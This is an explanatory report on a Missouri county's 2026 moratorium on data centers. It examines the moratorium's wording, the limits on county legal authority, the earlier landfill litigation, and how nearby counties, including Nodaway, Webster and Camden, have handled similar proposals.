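# The Pettis County, Missouri, moratorium on data centers

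## What the Pettis County Commission decided in October 2026

On Thursday 15 October 2026, the commission of Pettis County, a largely rural county in central Missouri, passed a temporary moratorium on data center development. The commission announced it in a press release the next day and gave no end date. The moratorium lasts until an economic development study, an environmental impact study, or both are completed. *Pettis County Commission places moratorium on data centers* (Shiner, 2026) reported the decision that Friday evening for ABC 17, a television station in Columbia, Missouri.

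Mattoon, Illinois, which passed its own moratorium in September, defined the term for residents as "a temporary pause or suspension of activity" in *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Local governments use moratoriums to hold back a kind of building while they study it or write rules for it. A moratorium is not a ban, and a county that passes one may still decide that it wants the kind of building it has paused.

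A data center is a building or campus of computers that store and process data. Data centers have existed for decades, many small enough to pass for warehouses or offices. AI has increased their scale, because training and running models takes thousands of specialized chips operating around the clock. The chips need a large, steady supply of electricity, and the operator has to remove their heat, often with water. A developer planning a big campus therefore looks for a wide, flat, cheap tract near a high-voltage power line, which describes a lot of farmland.

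Missouri has plenty of such land, and its state government wants the business. Hills (2026) reported in August that companies are planning more large data centers on the Missouri side of the Kansas City area and that Governor Mike Kehoe, a Republican, has been courting them. A data center has also been proposed in central Missouri, near the town of Eldon in Miller County, southeast of Pettis. Residents questioned their county commissioners about it in November and believed it would need 50 megawatts, according to The Lake Sun's *Miller County Commission fields questions about proposed data center* (2026).

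Opposition has grown along with the proposals. On 17 June, speakers in the rotunda of the state Capitol in Jefferson City objected to data centers planned for rural communities (Parker, 2026, *Transparency, environmental concerns take center stage at data center meetings*). Opponents across the Midwest and South cite water use, energy use and noise (MPR News, 2026, *As people protest data centers across the Heartland, lawmakers rush to regulate*). *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns against lawmakers* (Edgell, 2026) describes a coalition from across the political spectrum, and local officials scrambling to draft regulations while residents accused them of secrecy.

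### The county and its commission

Three elected commissioners, one presiding and two associate, run Pettis County, which, like most Missouri counties, has no mayor or council. Much of their work is on small matters. In the week of 28 September they worked on the employee handbook, awarded a road contract to an excavating firm, heard a quarterly report from the University of Missouri's extension service, met an attorney and a resident about a lane, and issued a proclamation on domestic violence, according to the Sedalia Democrat's *The Commission holds work session for proposed solar ordinance*. They now also have to choose a study of an unfamiliar industry and judge whether it is good enough.

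The commissioners' authority over land use matters most in the unincorporated area, the land outside any city's limits, where no city council makes the rules. This area includes nearly all of Pettis County's land and about half of its people. The 2020 census counted 42,980 residents in the county, 21,725 of them in Sedalia, the county seat. The rest live in a few much smaller towns or on the surrounding farmland.

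Sedalia is an industrial town as well as a farm town. Tyson Foods processes chicken there, and Nucor runs a steel mill that melts scrap with electricity, so the area already has a very heavy user of power. Evergy, a utility based in Kansas City, supplies Sedalia, and an electric cooperative serves much of the countryside.

The county also recruits industry. Its home page directs businesses to Economic Development Sedalia–Pettis County, which markets the area to industrial companies looking to relocate and tries to keep the ones already there. On 30 September, fifteen days before the moratorium, the commissioners attended that organization's grand opening with Congressman Mark Alford. Their vote on data centers is therefore unlikely to reflect hostility to industry in general.

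### What the wording requires

The moratorium lasts "until an economic development study, an environmental impact study, or both" are complete, and the commission decides which are necessary. Under these terms, the commissioners could order only an economic study and allow data centers once it is complete, without anyone having examined the effects on wells or noise. They could also require both studies and keep the moratorium in place for much longer.

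The names of the studies also do not determine how thorough the work must be. "Environmental impact study" sounds like the environmental impact statement that federal law requires before a federal agency takes an action with major effects on the environment. The federal statement follows a set procedure that includes a published draft and a public comment period. That requirement does not apply to a county making its own decision, and Missouri has no comparable general law for state and local governments. Unless the commissioners write a specification, either a long field survey or a consultant's short memorandum could be called an environmental impact study.

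Much depends on who does the studies. Economic Development Sedalia–Pettis County is the obvious local candidate for the economic study, but it has a stake in the result because its job is to attract companies. The university's extension service, which already reports to the commission every quarter, has less of a stake. The county would probably have to hire a specialist firm for the environmental work. If a developer paid the firm, the county would save money, but residents would have reason to distrust the result.

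The moratorium's oddest feature is that it ends when a study is complete. Most counties set a date. Harvey County, Kansas, for instance, stopped data centers in its unincorporated area in January 2026 and set the end of 2028 as the limit, according to the Hutch Post's *Harvey County Commission places moratorium on data center developments* (2026). A date helps everyone plan, and it forces officials either to finish their work or to vote again in public. If the Pettis County commissioners never order a study, the moratorium has no natural end, and if they accept a quick one, it could be over in weeks. They could also dispute whether the study is complete by refusing to accept a consultant's report.

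The Pettis announcement ties the end of the moratorium to the completion of a study, not to the adoption of new rules. By contrast, when another county board passed a one-year moratorium in April, it gave a new task force the year to write zoning standards, MPR News reported. In Pettis County, a developer who arrived the day after the study was complete would face whatever rules the county had in October, unless the commissioners had written new ones. They may well intend to do so, and a study would help them.

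The moratorium probably does not apply inside cities such as Sedalia. The commission stopped data center development "in the county", which geographically includes Sedalia, but in practice a Missouri county's planning and zoning rules apply only to unincorporated land, and Sedalia's council makes its own. An owner whose land touches the city limits can ask the city to annex it, which could move a data center site outside the commission's jurisdiction while the moratorium is still in force.

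Other governments have addressed some of these points explicitly. In June, the commissioners of Webster County, in southwest Missouri, limited their moratorium to unincorporated areas and explained that they did not intend to stop projects already under construction (Whitehurst, 2026, *County Adopts Six-Month Moratorium*). They had in mind a particular data center that a developer was already building. The council in Mattoon set a minimum size of 21,780 square feet, or half an acre, which excludes a hospital's server room or a small telephone facility. Without such a threshold, "data center development" could describe either of those or a campus of several hundred acres.

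Supporting works are harder to deal with. A large data center commonly needs substations, switchyards, transmission lines, water storage, wastewater works and backup generators, some of them on other sites. If the moratorium covers only the building that holds the computers, a utility could build a substation for a future data center while the county is still studying whether to have one. But halting every substation would also block those that serve homes and farms. A workable order would have to cover a facility only if its main use is to serve a data center, and the county would have to establish that use before construction began.

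It is unclear how the commissioners voted, what reasons they gave, whether any company had approached them, and whether they have ordered a study since. The moratorium itself is poor evidence that a company had approached them. Harvey County's commissioners unanimously closed an area to data centers even though nobody had applied to build one there.

### The solar ordinance

The commission also considered another kind of large development that autumn, solar energy. On Tuesday 29 September, the commissioners held a work session on a proposed solar ordinance, or local law, which the Sedalia Democrat listed as Ordinance #10-2026-1898. The number appears to begin with a month and year, which would mean that the commissioners expected to act on it in October. It is uncertain whether they did, or what limits they had in mind.

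On the day Pettis County passed its moratorium, KBIA reported in *Pilot Grove Solar project meeting sparks heated debate* (2026) that a meeting about a solar project had turned into a heated argument in Cooper County, which borders Pettis to the east. Leaders there defended a Chapter 100 agreement, under which a Missouri local government issues bonds for a project and lowers its property tax. They said the agreement would guarantee that money stayed in the county. Residents answered that it did little to address their fears of water pollution and falling property values.

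People raise much the same objections to data centers as to solar farms, and Webster County covered both, along with wind turbines and battery storage, in a single moratorium. The Pettis commissioners handled them separately. They had a numbered draft on solar to work through more than two weeks before they stopped data centers pending a study, plausibly because solar farms were more familiar and other counties had rules to borrow, while the commissioners did not yet know what they wanted to require of data centers. A developer may still want a solar farm to help power a data center, in which case approval of the solar farm would not decide anything about the data center.

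On 1 October, two days after the solar work session, the commissioners held a closed session under the legal-matters provision of Missouri's open-meetings law. They did not state the subject. The session may have concerned the moratorium, given its timing, but the county had other reasons to talk to its lawyers. In June the commissioners had amended their solid waste ordinance to comply with a judge's ruling, as KSIS Radio reported in *Pettis County Commission Amends Solid Waste Management Ordinance* (2026).

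## Whether the county has the power to enforce a moratorium

A Missouri county has no general power to govern. In *Jeremy and Janice Borron, Appellant v. Buck Farrenkopf* (1999), Judge Lowenstein wrote for the state's Court of Appeals that a county has only the powers the state expressly grants it, those fairly implied in the express powers, and those essential to carrying out its declared purposes. Anything a county does beyond these powers is void. A few counties have charters that give them more freedom, but Pettis County is not one of them.

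The commissioners therefore need a state law to support their moratorium, and it is unclear which one they relied on. Zoning would be the best support, but the county probably has no zoning. Without it, the commissioners can refuse to help a data center developer, but they would struggle to persuade a court to stop the developer from building on private land.

### Planning and zoning

In a county with planning and zoning, a developer needs approval before building, and during a moratorium officials stop giving it. Even if no statute mentions moratoriums, a court could find that the county's power to write zoning rules implies the power to impose one.

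Commissioners cannot adopt zoning by their own vote because Chapter 64 of Missouri's statutes requires an election. Under *Section 64.885* of the Missouri Revised Statutes (2017), they may ask voters, "Shall county planning and zoning be adopted?", and must go ahead if a majority votes yes. They then ask a planning commission to recommend the boundaries of zoning districts and the rules for each, under *Section 64.860* of the Missouri Revised Statutes (2017). The law also provides for a hearing on the plan and lets a city protest it. This process would probably take months, so a county without zoning cannot use it against a developer who is ready to build.

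Pettis County most likely has no zoning. Before 2022, when a company wanted to build a landfill there, the commissioners consulted landowners and residents and concluded that people did not want planning and zoning restrictions "across the entire County", according to a press release that the local radio station KSIS carried as *Pettis County Considers County Ordinance, Host Agreement for Solid Waste Disposal*. Zoning is meant to deal with land uses such as landfills, but the commissioners planned to handle this one through a contract and a separate ordinance.

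Pettis County's *Planning and Zoning* page suggests that the county does have zoning, because it describes an office responsible for zoning ordinances and development standards in the unincorporated area. But the page is a placeholder with no ordinance, map or application form. It promises information "soon" and refers questions to the commissioners. Jaspector's *Pettis County, MO* (2026), an entry in a directory of building permits, lists no published county-wide permit program either. The directory is a weak source, but a working zoning system would be hard to miss, because it needs an election result, a map of districts and a way to apply.

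Voters may have approved zoning since the press release, or the county may have zoned only some of its land. The county clerk could settle the question by providing the election result.

A moratorium may have very little to suspend in a county without zoning. Callaway County, also in central Missouri, has no zoning, and its commission told builders in *Planning & Zoning* (2022) that they needed no building or occupancy permits in the unincorporated area. It referred them to three people who handled sewage, floodplains and county highways. In Ozark County, on the Arkansas border, Presiding Commissioner Terry Newton told residents that data center companies "don't have to approach us at all", and County Clerk Brian Wise added that someone could put up a skyscraper next door tomorrow (Ozark County Times, *Commissioners hear more concerns on AI data centers*).

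Where builders need no approval, a moratorium can still limit what the commissioners themselves will do. For example, they can decline to negotiate a Chapter 100 agreement or to improve a road for a developer. This is plainly within their power, and it matters because companies that build large data centers often want a lower property tax. Such a moratorium would not stop a company willing to pay the full tax.

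Alternatively, the commissioners may mean that nobody is allowed to build a data center on private land. That would forbid something that previously needed no permission, and they would have to find the authority outside the zoning law. In May, the commissioners of Webster County, which has no zoning, acknowledged that their authority might be more limited than residents' proposals assumed, according to *Commission*, a notice on the county's website (Pickel, 2026), but they passed a moratorium four weeks later.

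### Health ordinances

Missouri counties without zoning often rely on their public health powers. Under *Section 192.300* of the Missouri Revised Statutes (2021), county commissioners may make rules that tend to enhance public health and "prevent the entrance of infectious, contagious, communicable or dangerous diseases". Anyone who breaks such a rule commits a misdemeanor, and the commissioners can start the prosecution themselves. The draft of the Nodaway County Commission's *An Order and Ordinance Enacting a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) relies on this section and on another that covers county affairs.

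The Borron case is the best precedent for a county that wants to use section 192.300 this way. Jeremy and Janice Borron owned 1,120 acres in Linn County, in northern Missouri, and planned to keep about 18,000 hogs and 2,750 sows there. The county required a permit for large livestock operations and set minimum distances between them and homes. The Borrons argued that the rules amounted to zoning, and that Missouri's zoning law did not let counties zone farm buildings. Lowenstein conceded that the rules had "a zoning quality" but upheld them because their purpose was to protect health. The county had technical evidence linking livestock waste to polluted groundwater and disease.

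A county can therefore require permits and set minimum distances without zoning, provided it can show a danger to health. Other Missouri courts have let St. Louis County license tobacco sellers and Boone County require rabies vaccinations and leashes for dogs. But in 2017 an appeals court refused to let St. Louis County use the section to set minimum standards for police. The court held that an ordinance must both enhance health and prevent disease, so a general benefit to residents' welfare is not enough.

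The range of diseases the section covers is debatable. The Network for Public Health Law's *Authority of Third-Class Counties to Adopt a Nuisance Abatement Ordinance* (2024), a legal memorandum, describes health ordinances as limited to keeping out infectious diseases. That seems too narrow, since the courts accepted the tobacco ordinance, which did not target an infectious disease.

For data centers, contaminated wastewater and diesel exhaust from backup generators fit the section best, because scientists can trace how either one leads to illness. Constant noise is harder to present as a disease that enters the county. Higher electricity bills, lost farmland and falling property values have nothing to do with disease. If the Pettis commissioners order only an economic study, they will struggle to defend the moratorium as a health measure.

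Under *Section 192.290* of the Missouri Revised Statutes (2021), state health rules override local ones, although a county may add rules consistent with them. Since 2019, a county has been unable to use a health ordinance to regulate farms more strictly than state environmental law does, which undoes much of what Linn County won against the Borrons.

In the 2021 version of section 192.300, the farm exception bars county health ordinances from being stricter than the regulations of the Missouri Department of Natural Resources only for agricultural operations, so it would not protect a data center. *Maryville Passes Moratorium on Large Scale Projects* (Sheridan Express, 2026), a local news post, describes the exception too broadly, as a limit on all county health ordinances.

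The county also has to publish a health ordinance in a local newspaper in three successive weeks, no later than thirty days after adopting it. For an order of 15 October, the deadline is the middle of November. A press release would not be enough, and a developer facing prosecution would check whether the county had met the requirement.

### Roads and other county affairs

Under *Section 49.650* of the Missouri Revised Statutes (2023), counties without a charter may pass ordinances on seven subjects where state law has not already provided for them. The subjects include county roads, storm water, nuisances and the promotion of economic development to create jobs.

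The commissioners have some influence through their control of county roads. Building a large data center takes many truck trips, and the county could set weight limits, approve new entrances and make the developer pay for damage. But the state is responsible for the main highways through Pettis County, US 50 and US 65, and a company with land beside one of them might hardly need a county road. The commissioners would also have trouble explaining why a truck carrying transformers could not use a road open to equally heavy trucks carrying grain or gravel.

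The other subjects give less support for a moratorium. The Network for Public Health Law read the nuisance power as covering only the county's own property. The legislature has given twelve named counties wider powers over nuisances, but Pettis is not one of them, and those powers mainly cover trash, abandoned vehicles and weeds. The county can also hardly abate a nuisance from a building that does not exist yet. A storm water ordinance could require ponds to catch the runoff from a large roof and parking lot, but runoff would be a poor reason to forbid the building. The commissioners could argue that a pause promotes economic development by protecting the power and water that existing employers need. That argument is weak, but it would give the economic study a legal purpose.

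Counties also cannot use Section 49.650 to govern public utilities, telecommunications companies or rural electric cooperatives. This limits the county's control over the substations and transmission lines that a data center needs. Missouri's Supreme Court once struck down the city of Crestwood's ban on new overhead transmission lines because the legislature had put electric companies under the state's Public Service Commission. Even if the county could stop a data center, it probably could not stop a utility from building the power lines to it.

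The county's legal class is about to change, though this should make little difference. Missouri classifies counties by the assessed value of their property. The Missouri Revised Statutes (2017) define the fourth class, which includes Pettis, as counties that reached the second class before August 1988 and would otherwise have fallen to the third. KMMO (2026), a local radio station, reported that Pettis will move to the third class on 1 January 2027 because its assessed value has been too low for five years in a row. Both classes adopt zoning in the same way. Third-class counties cannot use section 49.650 to regulate farming, but that limit does not cover data centers.

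### The landfill order

Pettis County has already been to court over an attempt to keep out a landfill, which Presidio Environmental Services wanted to build on 628 acres north of La Monte, a small town west of Sedalia. At first, the commissioners negotiated an agreement under which the company would pay the county a fee for every ton of waste, and they argued that the Department of Natural Resources had the expertise to regulate landfills without more county rules, according to the press release on KSIS.

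By early 2022 the county had become much stricter. Order 01-2022 #1841 set rules for solid waste, including minimum distances (setbacks) between a landfill and its surroundings. A lawsuit, which Presidio joined, followed in May, and the case moved to Moniteau County in December.

In the first major ruling, on 10 April 2024, the circuit court found that the order substantially conformed to state law, with one minor exception. The commissioners called this "an important victory" in a press release published by KSIS, *Pettis County's Solid Waste Ordinance is Valid, Circuit Court Says*. But the court had considered the order only in general terms and had not decided whether the rules were valid as applied to the landfills that companies were proposing.

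On 8 October 2025 Judge Kenneth Hayden struck down four provisions of the county's landfill order (KMMO, 2025). The most important were the setbacks, which he found effectively blocked any new landfill in the county, although state law allows landfills. Earlier drafts of the order had less restrictive setbacks, and the county had not hired a consultant to study whether landfills harmed health in the way it claimed. Hayden also criticized the commissioners for leaving out several dangers that residents had raised at public hearings. The order did not mention trash fires, limit the height of a landfill, or set a distance from sources of drinking water.

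Another provision required a company to obtain its state permit before the county would issue one. But state law requires the Department of Natural Resources to check that a landfill complies with local rules before issuing a permit, so the county and the department could each have been left waiting for the other. Hayden also struck down a ban on permit transfers between owners, which state law expressly allows, but left the rest of the order in place.

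The commissioners replied that they were "evaluating all available options" (KSIS, *Pettis County Commission Promises to 'Take Action'*). It is unclear whether they appealed. They amended the order in June 2026 to comply with a judge's ruling, which suggests they had either accepted Hayden's decision or run out of ways to fight it.

The setbacks failed because a local government may add requirements to the state's but may not prohibit what state law permits, a distinction Lowenstein had also drawn in the Borron case. Springfield, for example, could make liquor stores buy a city license on top of their state license, but it could not have banned liquor sales. Under this test, a setback is a regulation unless it is so large that it leaves no suitable land, in which case it is a ban.

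A data center developer would find it harder to argue that the county was forbidding something the state had approved. Missouri does not issue a permit for a data center as a whole, as it does for a landfill, although a developer may need state permits for generators or wastewater. But Missouri's landfill law also assumes that counties will have their own rules, since the state checks whether applicants comply with them. The county would have no such law to rely on for data centers. It would therefore be more likely to lose because the state had never given it the power to impose a moratorium than because the moratorium contradicted state law.

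### The study condition and the missing end date

A year and a week after Hayden's ruling, the commissioners made their data center moratorium depend on studies. It is unclear whether the ruling influenced them. Governments elsewhere also study data centers during moratoriums, so the ruling isn't needed to explain the condition.

It partly answers one of Hayden's criticisms. An environmental study that measured generator exhaust and tested wells could help the county defend permanent rules, but until it is finished, it offers little evidence for the moratorium itself. An economic study would not show any harm to health. The commissioners would also have to use what they learned. If a consultant recommended a setback of 1,000 feet and they adopted one of two miles without explaining why, they would be repeating a mistake they made with the landfill.

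Travis Elliott, an attorney who advised Nodaway County's commissioners in May, thought a moratorium meant to keep data centers out completely would be the hardest to defend. He thought it would be almost as bad to declare one and hope the problem went away. He recommended a moratorium of six to twelve months, during which the county should gather information on the advantages and disadvantages of data centers and on its own powers, according to Sheridan Express. On paper, the Pettis commissioners have followed his advice to gather information, but they have set no time limit.

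The moratorium's length could also matter under federal law. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners sought compensation for moratoriums that stopped them from building near Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The US Supreme Court held that a temporary ban on building is not automatically a taking of property, but said courts may need to be especially skeptical of a moratorium that lasts more than a year. If the Pettis commissioners never order a study, a landowner with a willing buyer could be a fairly sympathetic plaintiff.

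There is little Missouri case law on the question. Newton, in Ozark County, told residents that courts were overturning similar moratoriums, but he did not name a case. Elliott found few rulings on moratoriums and data centers. His account is more reliable because he had been researching the law for a client.

### Camden County's ordinance

Camden County, at the Lake of the Ozarks, chose permanent rules. Its commissioners adopted Ordinance 04-24-2026 on 24 April by two votes, with none recorded against, according to Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026), an automated summary of the meeting. Sheridan Express reported that the ordinance gives the county control over every data center permit, including the power to revoke one, but questioned whether it would survive a lawsuit.

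The doubt arises because Camden County's ordinance applies beyond the area the county has zoned. Voters approved the zoning in 1997, according to Camden County's *Unified Land-Use Code* (2022), but it extends only three miles from the lake, leaving out much of the county's rural land. A board updating the code was drafting an appendix on data centers when the commissioners took the text and adopted it as a countywide ordinance. This account comes from *DATA CENTER DRAMA WHERE SECRECY RULES THE DAY* by Shield, a board member who strongly opposes data centers.

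A developer could argue that Camden County had imposed zoning on land outside its zoning district. The county commission's meeting agenda would support this argument, because it listed the ordinance as an update to the land-use code. The county could answer, as Linn County did, that rules resembling zoning are lawful if they protect health. To win, it would probably need evidence about data centers as strong as Linn County's evidence about hogs.

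Some opponents of data centers dislike this approach for a different reason. Newton thought an ordinance like Camden's merely created loopholes, the Ozark County Times reported in *Residents voice opposition of AI data centers at county meeting*. Wise called the ordinance of another Missouri county, which he did not name, a "road map" for a developer with enough money and said he would burn it, the paper reported in *Commissioners report back after attending forum on AI data centers*.

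They are right that a permit system gives a company a way to build. But that also makes the system easier to defend, since Hayden objected to setbacks that left no way to open a landfill. Commissioners who want rules that survive a lawsuit may have to accept that some data center could meet them.

Wise went further and told residents that a county could not single out data centers for a ban even if it had zoning. "They would sue us, and they would win," he said, according to the Ozark County Times' *Commission continues to affirm opposition to AI data centers*. He probably overstated this, because zoning routinely allows one kind of business where it forbids another. His warning is more convincing for a county without zoning, which needs another legal basis for treating a data center differently from a warehouse.

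### The dispute in Hood County, Texas

Hood County, Texas, southwest of Fort Worth, abandoned a proposed moratorium over the same basic question. The county had at least four proposed data centers. One, a 2,600-acre development, could use up to five gigawatts, a hundred times the 50 megawatts that residents expected the one in Miller County to use. The commissioners considered pausing new industrial development for six months while they studied its effects on water, electricity and air quality.

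Eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney revealed a letter to the Texas attorney general from State Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Republican who chaired the Senate's committee on local government. Bettencourt wrote that counties had no constitutional or statutory authority to impose development moratoriums, and asked the attorney general to investigate any that tried. The commissioners then voted 3–2 against the pause, the Texas Tribune reported. Commissioner Dave Eagle called Bettencourt's letter "a threat letter".

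Bettencourt's argument would be familiar to a Missouri judge, but not all of it applies in Missouri. He maintained that a Texas county has only the powers that the constitution or a statute expressly gives it. Missouri counties also have powers fairly implied by their express powers, so a short pause is a little easier to defend there. He also relied on a Texas law, House Bill 2559, which has no force in Missouri. No court ruled on his argument because the commissioners backed down.

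The vote shows how much a threat of legal action can achieve. Hood County would have had to defend its moratorium against the state's lawyers. Pettis County spent more than three years in court over the landfill order, so it has good reason to consider the cost before it tries to enforce a moratorium against a large technology company.

### State legislation

The Missouri legislature could settle the question by expressly allowing counties to pause data centers or by removing whatever power they have to do so. By June 2026, according to KBIA's *'They're already here'* (2026), its efforts to regulate the industry had stalled while companies continued to expand. That left counties with general laws that were not written for data centers.

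The legislature made an exception for farms in 2019 and could protect data centers the same way. A sentence or two in section 192.300 would be enough to stop counties from using health ordinances against them. Section 49.650 expressly reserves the legislature's right to broaden or limit the powers the section grants. In 2025 state Senator Tracy McCreery introduced *Senate Bill No. 400*, which would have replaced section 192.300 with a new version.

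The next legislative session begins in January 2027, and legislators could start filing bills for it on 1 December. It is unclear whether any of those bills would change what counties can do about data centers. A bill to widen county powers would need the signature of Governor Kehoe, who has been courting the industry, or enough votes to override his veto. Counties may not push hard for one either. Layne Nance, an Ozark County commissioner, went to the Missouri Association of Counties' June meeting on data centers expecting to find allies against them. He said that no commissioner who spoke there opposed data centers and that several wanted to know how to attract one.

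## Six-month moratoria in Nodaway and Webster counties

Webster and Nodaway counties adopted six-month moratoria on data centers in the summer of 2026, before Pettis County acted, and published their terms. Neither has countywide zoning, so their commissioners faced the same legal problem that Pettis County probably faces. Webster County, east of Springfield, adopted its moratorium in June, when a developer was already building a data center there. Nodaway County, on the Iowa border, followed on 21 July, when the developer there had not yet bought any land.

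### The proposed data center near Maryville

The Nodaway commissioners discussed a possible project with ReLoad, a Chicago company, on 16 December 2025, but the public learned few details for months, according to *With little public notice, data center developers consider Nodaway County* (2026) by KXCV, a public radio station in Maryville, the county seat. Sheridan Express (2026) reported in May that Scale Microgrids, based in New Jersey, now manages the project and holds five-year options to buy 900 acres.

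The company's project, White Cloud Acres, would put a $6.3 billion AI data center and a 600-megawatt gas-fired power plant beside US 71, about eight miles south of Maryville, according to KQ2's *Nodaway County Commissioners hold meeting with Scale Microgrids about proposed data center*. The plant's capacity would be twelve times the 50 megawatts that residents expect the data center in Miller County to need. Construction would take ten years, and the facility would last about 35, according to Sheridan Express' *$6 Billion Data Center Proposed for Southern Nodaway County* (2026). The company has not announced a tenant.

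Residents got their first public look at the plans on 2 June, at an open house where consultants stood beside posters. Many left frustrated, partly because they could not hear one another's questions or the answers. Two days later, Tim Schafer, an opponent, told the commissioners that the company's representatives had given him conflicting answers and admitted that the project would affect livestock, according to Sheridan Express' *Nodaway County Commission Weighing Data Center Moratorium Options* (2026). In May, he had objected to the loss of farmland, trees and wildlife, KQ2 reported.

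Water was one of the main worries. Dan Scheffler, a vice president at Scale Microgrids, told residents that the data center would have a closed-loop cooling system, which recirculates its water. The company would fill it with 1.5 million gallons and replace 30 percent of that every three years. Toilets and similar uses would take up to 12,000 gallons a day.

But the company has asked for about 100,000 gallons a day. The replacement water would average about 400 gallons a day, so the uses Scheffler described make up about an eighth of the request. The commissioners would need to find out whether the power plant needs much of the rest or the company is allowing for losses when it treats the water.

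The company also does not know where the water will come from. Scheffler said it planned to use treated wastewater from Maryville. The local water district was also considering expanding supply from Maryville, connecting to a pipeline serving Evergy, and drawing directly from the 102 River. Susie Strauch, a resident, pointed out that the company had taken an option on land along the river. Kim Mildward, the county's assistant economic developer, answered that the company had to look at several sources to improve its chances of getting a permit. Maryville would have some say if the company bought its wastewater, even though the site is outside the city. In May, the city had passed its own moratorium on large developments to evaluate their long-term effects, Sheridan Express (2026) reported.

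On noise, Scheffler said the nearest house was 2,220 feet away and all the others were more than half a mile away. The company would put parapets around the chillers and use fans that slow down in cool weather. Billy Mires, a rancher, objected that the sound study had left out noise from the gas-fired generation next to the data center.

The company estimated that the project would owe $1.1 billion in local taxes over 35 years, including roughly $900 million for the South Nodaway School District. It also projected 445 local construction jobs and about 591 permanent jobs, though the permanent figure may include jobs at other local businesses. Dakota Marti, a Buchanan County resident who attended the open house, expected a data center to employ very few people. The tax estimate is also uncertain, because Presiding Commissioner Bill Walker expected the company to ask for a Chapter 100 agreement,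 which would lower its property tax.

Scheffler also said that the project would not raise other customers' electricity rates, because it would have its own generation and because Evergy has a separate rate for very large users. Under that rate, new customers that need more than 75 megawatts must pay for their own infrastructure, sign long-term contracts and pay a minimum monthly bill. Evergy also supplies Sedalia, so the rate could protect other customers in Pettis County too, but it would not apply to a 50-megawatt data center.

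### What the Nodaway County order contains

Walker and the other two commissioners, Chris Burns and Scott Walk, approved the order unanimously after half an hour of public comments and questions. Walk was not sure whether it was "the right thing to do or the wrong thing to do", but thought the county had a right to some answers, according to KXCV's *Nodaway County commissioners approves a six month moratorium on data centers* (2026). The county's draft of 14 July matches the long passages KXCV quoted from the adopted version.

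The Nodaway County Commission began with findings, the reasons a government gives for making a rule:

- **Noise and light.** The commissioners want time to assess cooling systems and backup generators, and to decide what limits or setbacks the neighbors need.
- **Storm water.** Rain runs off roofs and pavement instead of soaking into the ground. The commissioners want to know whether this would cause erosion, flooding or water pollution downstream.
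- **Utilities.** They want to check whether a data center would reduce the water available to existing users or interrupt power to homes and medical systems.
- **Property.** They plan to examine the effects on neighboring land, the local tax base and the wider economy.
- **Emergencies.** They want to work out with first responders what planning a developer should do before construction.

Most of these findings are tentative. The commissioners found that data centers "may" use a lot of electricity and "could" affect nearby property, but they did not find that one would harm anyone's health. These findings are a better reason to study data centers than to pass a health ordinance. By comparison, Linn County had technical evidence about livestock waste when it defended its rules against the Borrons.

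Nodaway County's order is more careful than most, with findings, a definition of the use it restricts, and exemptions. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a study of local moratoriums on data centers and energy projects, examined 348 texts and found that fewer than one in four contained the findings courts expect, 59 percent did not define the use they restricted, and 77 percent had no exemptions.

The order defines a data center as a facility used primarily or substantially for processing or storing data that either covers at least 2,500 square feet or has at least 250 kilowatts of computing capacity. Both thresholds are low, since 2,500 square feet is about the size of a large house and 250 kilowatts is a tiny fraction of the power planned for White Cloud Acres. The definition includes cryptocurrency mines but excludes a business's own small server room. The commissioners can also add any future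 technology they consider substantially similar, which gives them a lot of discretion that a developer could challenge.

The moratorium also covers facilities that serve a data center, on or off the site, including substations, transmission lines, backup generators, gas-fired power plants, batteries, solar and wind farms, and water and wastewater works. A facility needs only to serve a data center "in substantial part", so the moratorium could apply to a substation that also supplied farms.

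Utilities, railroads and telecommunications companies may continue their core operations, but the exemption does not cover a data center or a facility that serves one. Evergy could therefore build an ordinary substation in the county but not one for White Cloud Acres. This may be the easiest part of the order to challenge, because counties cannot govern public utilities under section 49.650, one of the laws the commissioners relied on.

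The commissioners relied on their powers over nuisances, storm water, economic development and emergency management under section 49.650. They also relied on section 192.300, the health statute, and named noise, generator exhaust and declining water quality as possible health dangers.

Finally, they cited the zoning statutes in Chapter 64, under which the county could hold a vote on zoning if less strict measures are not enough. Before the vote, the commissioners could appoint a temporary planning commission for the county or for a single township.

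The moratorium ends automatically after six months, on 21 January 2027. The commissioners can end it sooner or extend it by up to six months. To extend it, they must vote at a public meeting and give written findings that they need more time. In June the commissioners had said a moratorium would last six to twelve months.

Projects are exempt if the developer had started physical construction, such as foundations, before the order. Grading the site does not count. This prevents a company from claiming an exemption by grading a site just before the vote, but it leaves some doubt about what a developer can do during the moratorium. Walker told residents that the company could probably remove trees but "can not move dirt". The order forbids construction but does not expressly forbid grading, so the company could argue that the county had treated the two as different. The county could answer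 that it drew the distinction only for the exemption.

To enforce the order, the county would ask a court for an injunction to stop construction. It could also seek a cease-and-desist order and ask the developer to pay its costs and attorneys' fees. In Missouri, each side normally pays its own lawyers unless a statute or contract provides otherwise, so the county may not recover those fees even if it wins. The moratorium also covers "the issuance of any permits", but without zoning the county has few permits to withhold.

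### How Nodaway County has used the time

The order requires the commissioners to research the effects of data centers and possible rules, and allows them to negotiate with developers. A contract could limit noise or water use even where the county lacked the power to impose those limits by ordinance, because the developer would have agreed to them.

Scale Microgrids had submitted a draft development agreement by early August. When opponents asked for a copy on 6 August, Burns and Walk replied that it contained little information and that they had many questions. Burns had highlighted so much of it for changes or clarification that the whole page was yellow, according to KXCV's *Nodaway County commissioners tell data center opponents a development agreement presented by* (2026). In July, Walker had said he would insist on knowing who would occupy the data center. It is unclear whether the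 commissioners have received answers or drafted any rules.

Residents have meanwhile pursued zoning. Nodaway Says No, a local group that opposes AI data centers, called a town hall for 12 October to discuss the data center, the power project and a proposal to zone White Cloud Township, according to *'Nodaway Says No' Town Hall to discuss White Cloud Acres Data Center* (Rainwater, 2026). The group invited the commissioners, the county assessor, the water district and the schools.

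In June, the commissioners had discouraged zoning. Burns called it "a very long process", and Walker estimated that it would cost the county $100,000 a year. Walker, who had once served on a zoning board, recalled that "we couldn't get people to press charges". Walk warned that a township would face the same difficulties as the county and could not zone retroactively. Retroactivity is less of an obstacle while the company has not started building, so supporters of zoning have a reason to hold a vote soon.

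The moratorium may not delay Scale Microgrids much. The water district's timetable put permitting in the second quarter of 2027 and the start of construction in the fourth. Sheridan Express (2026) reported that the Missouri Department of Natural Resources had not posted a permit application from the company by 11 June. Even if the commissioners extended the moratorium to its limit, it would end in July 2027, before construction was due to begin. The company therefore has little reason to sue over the delay and may prefer to spend the time negotiating.

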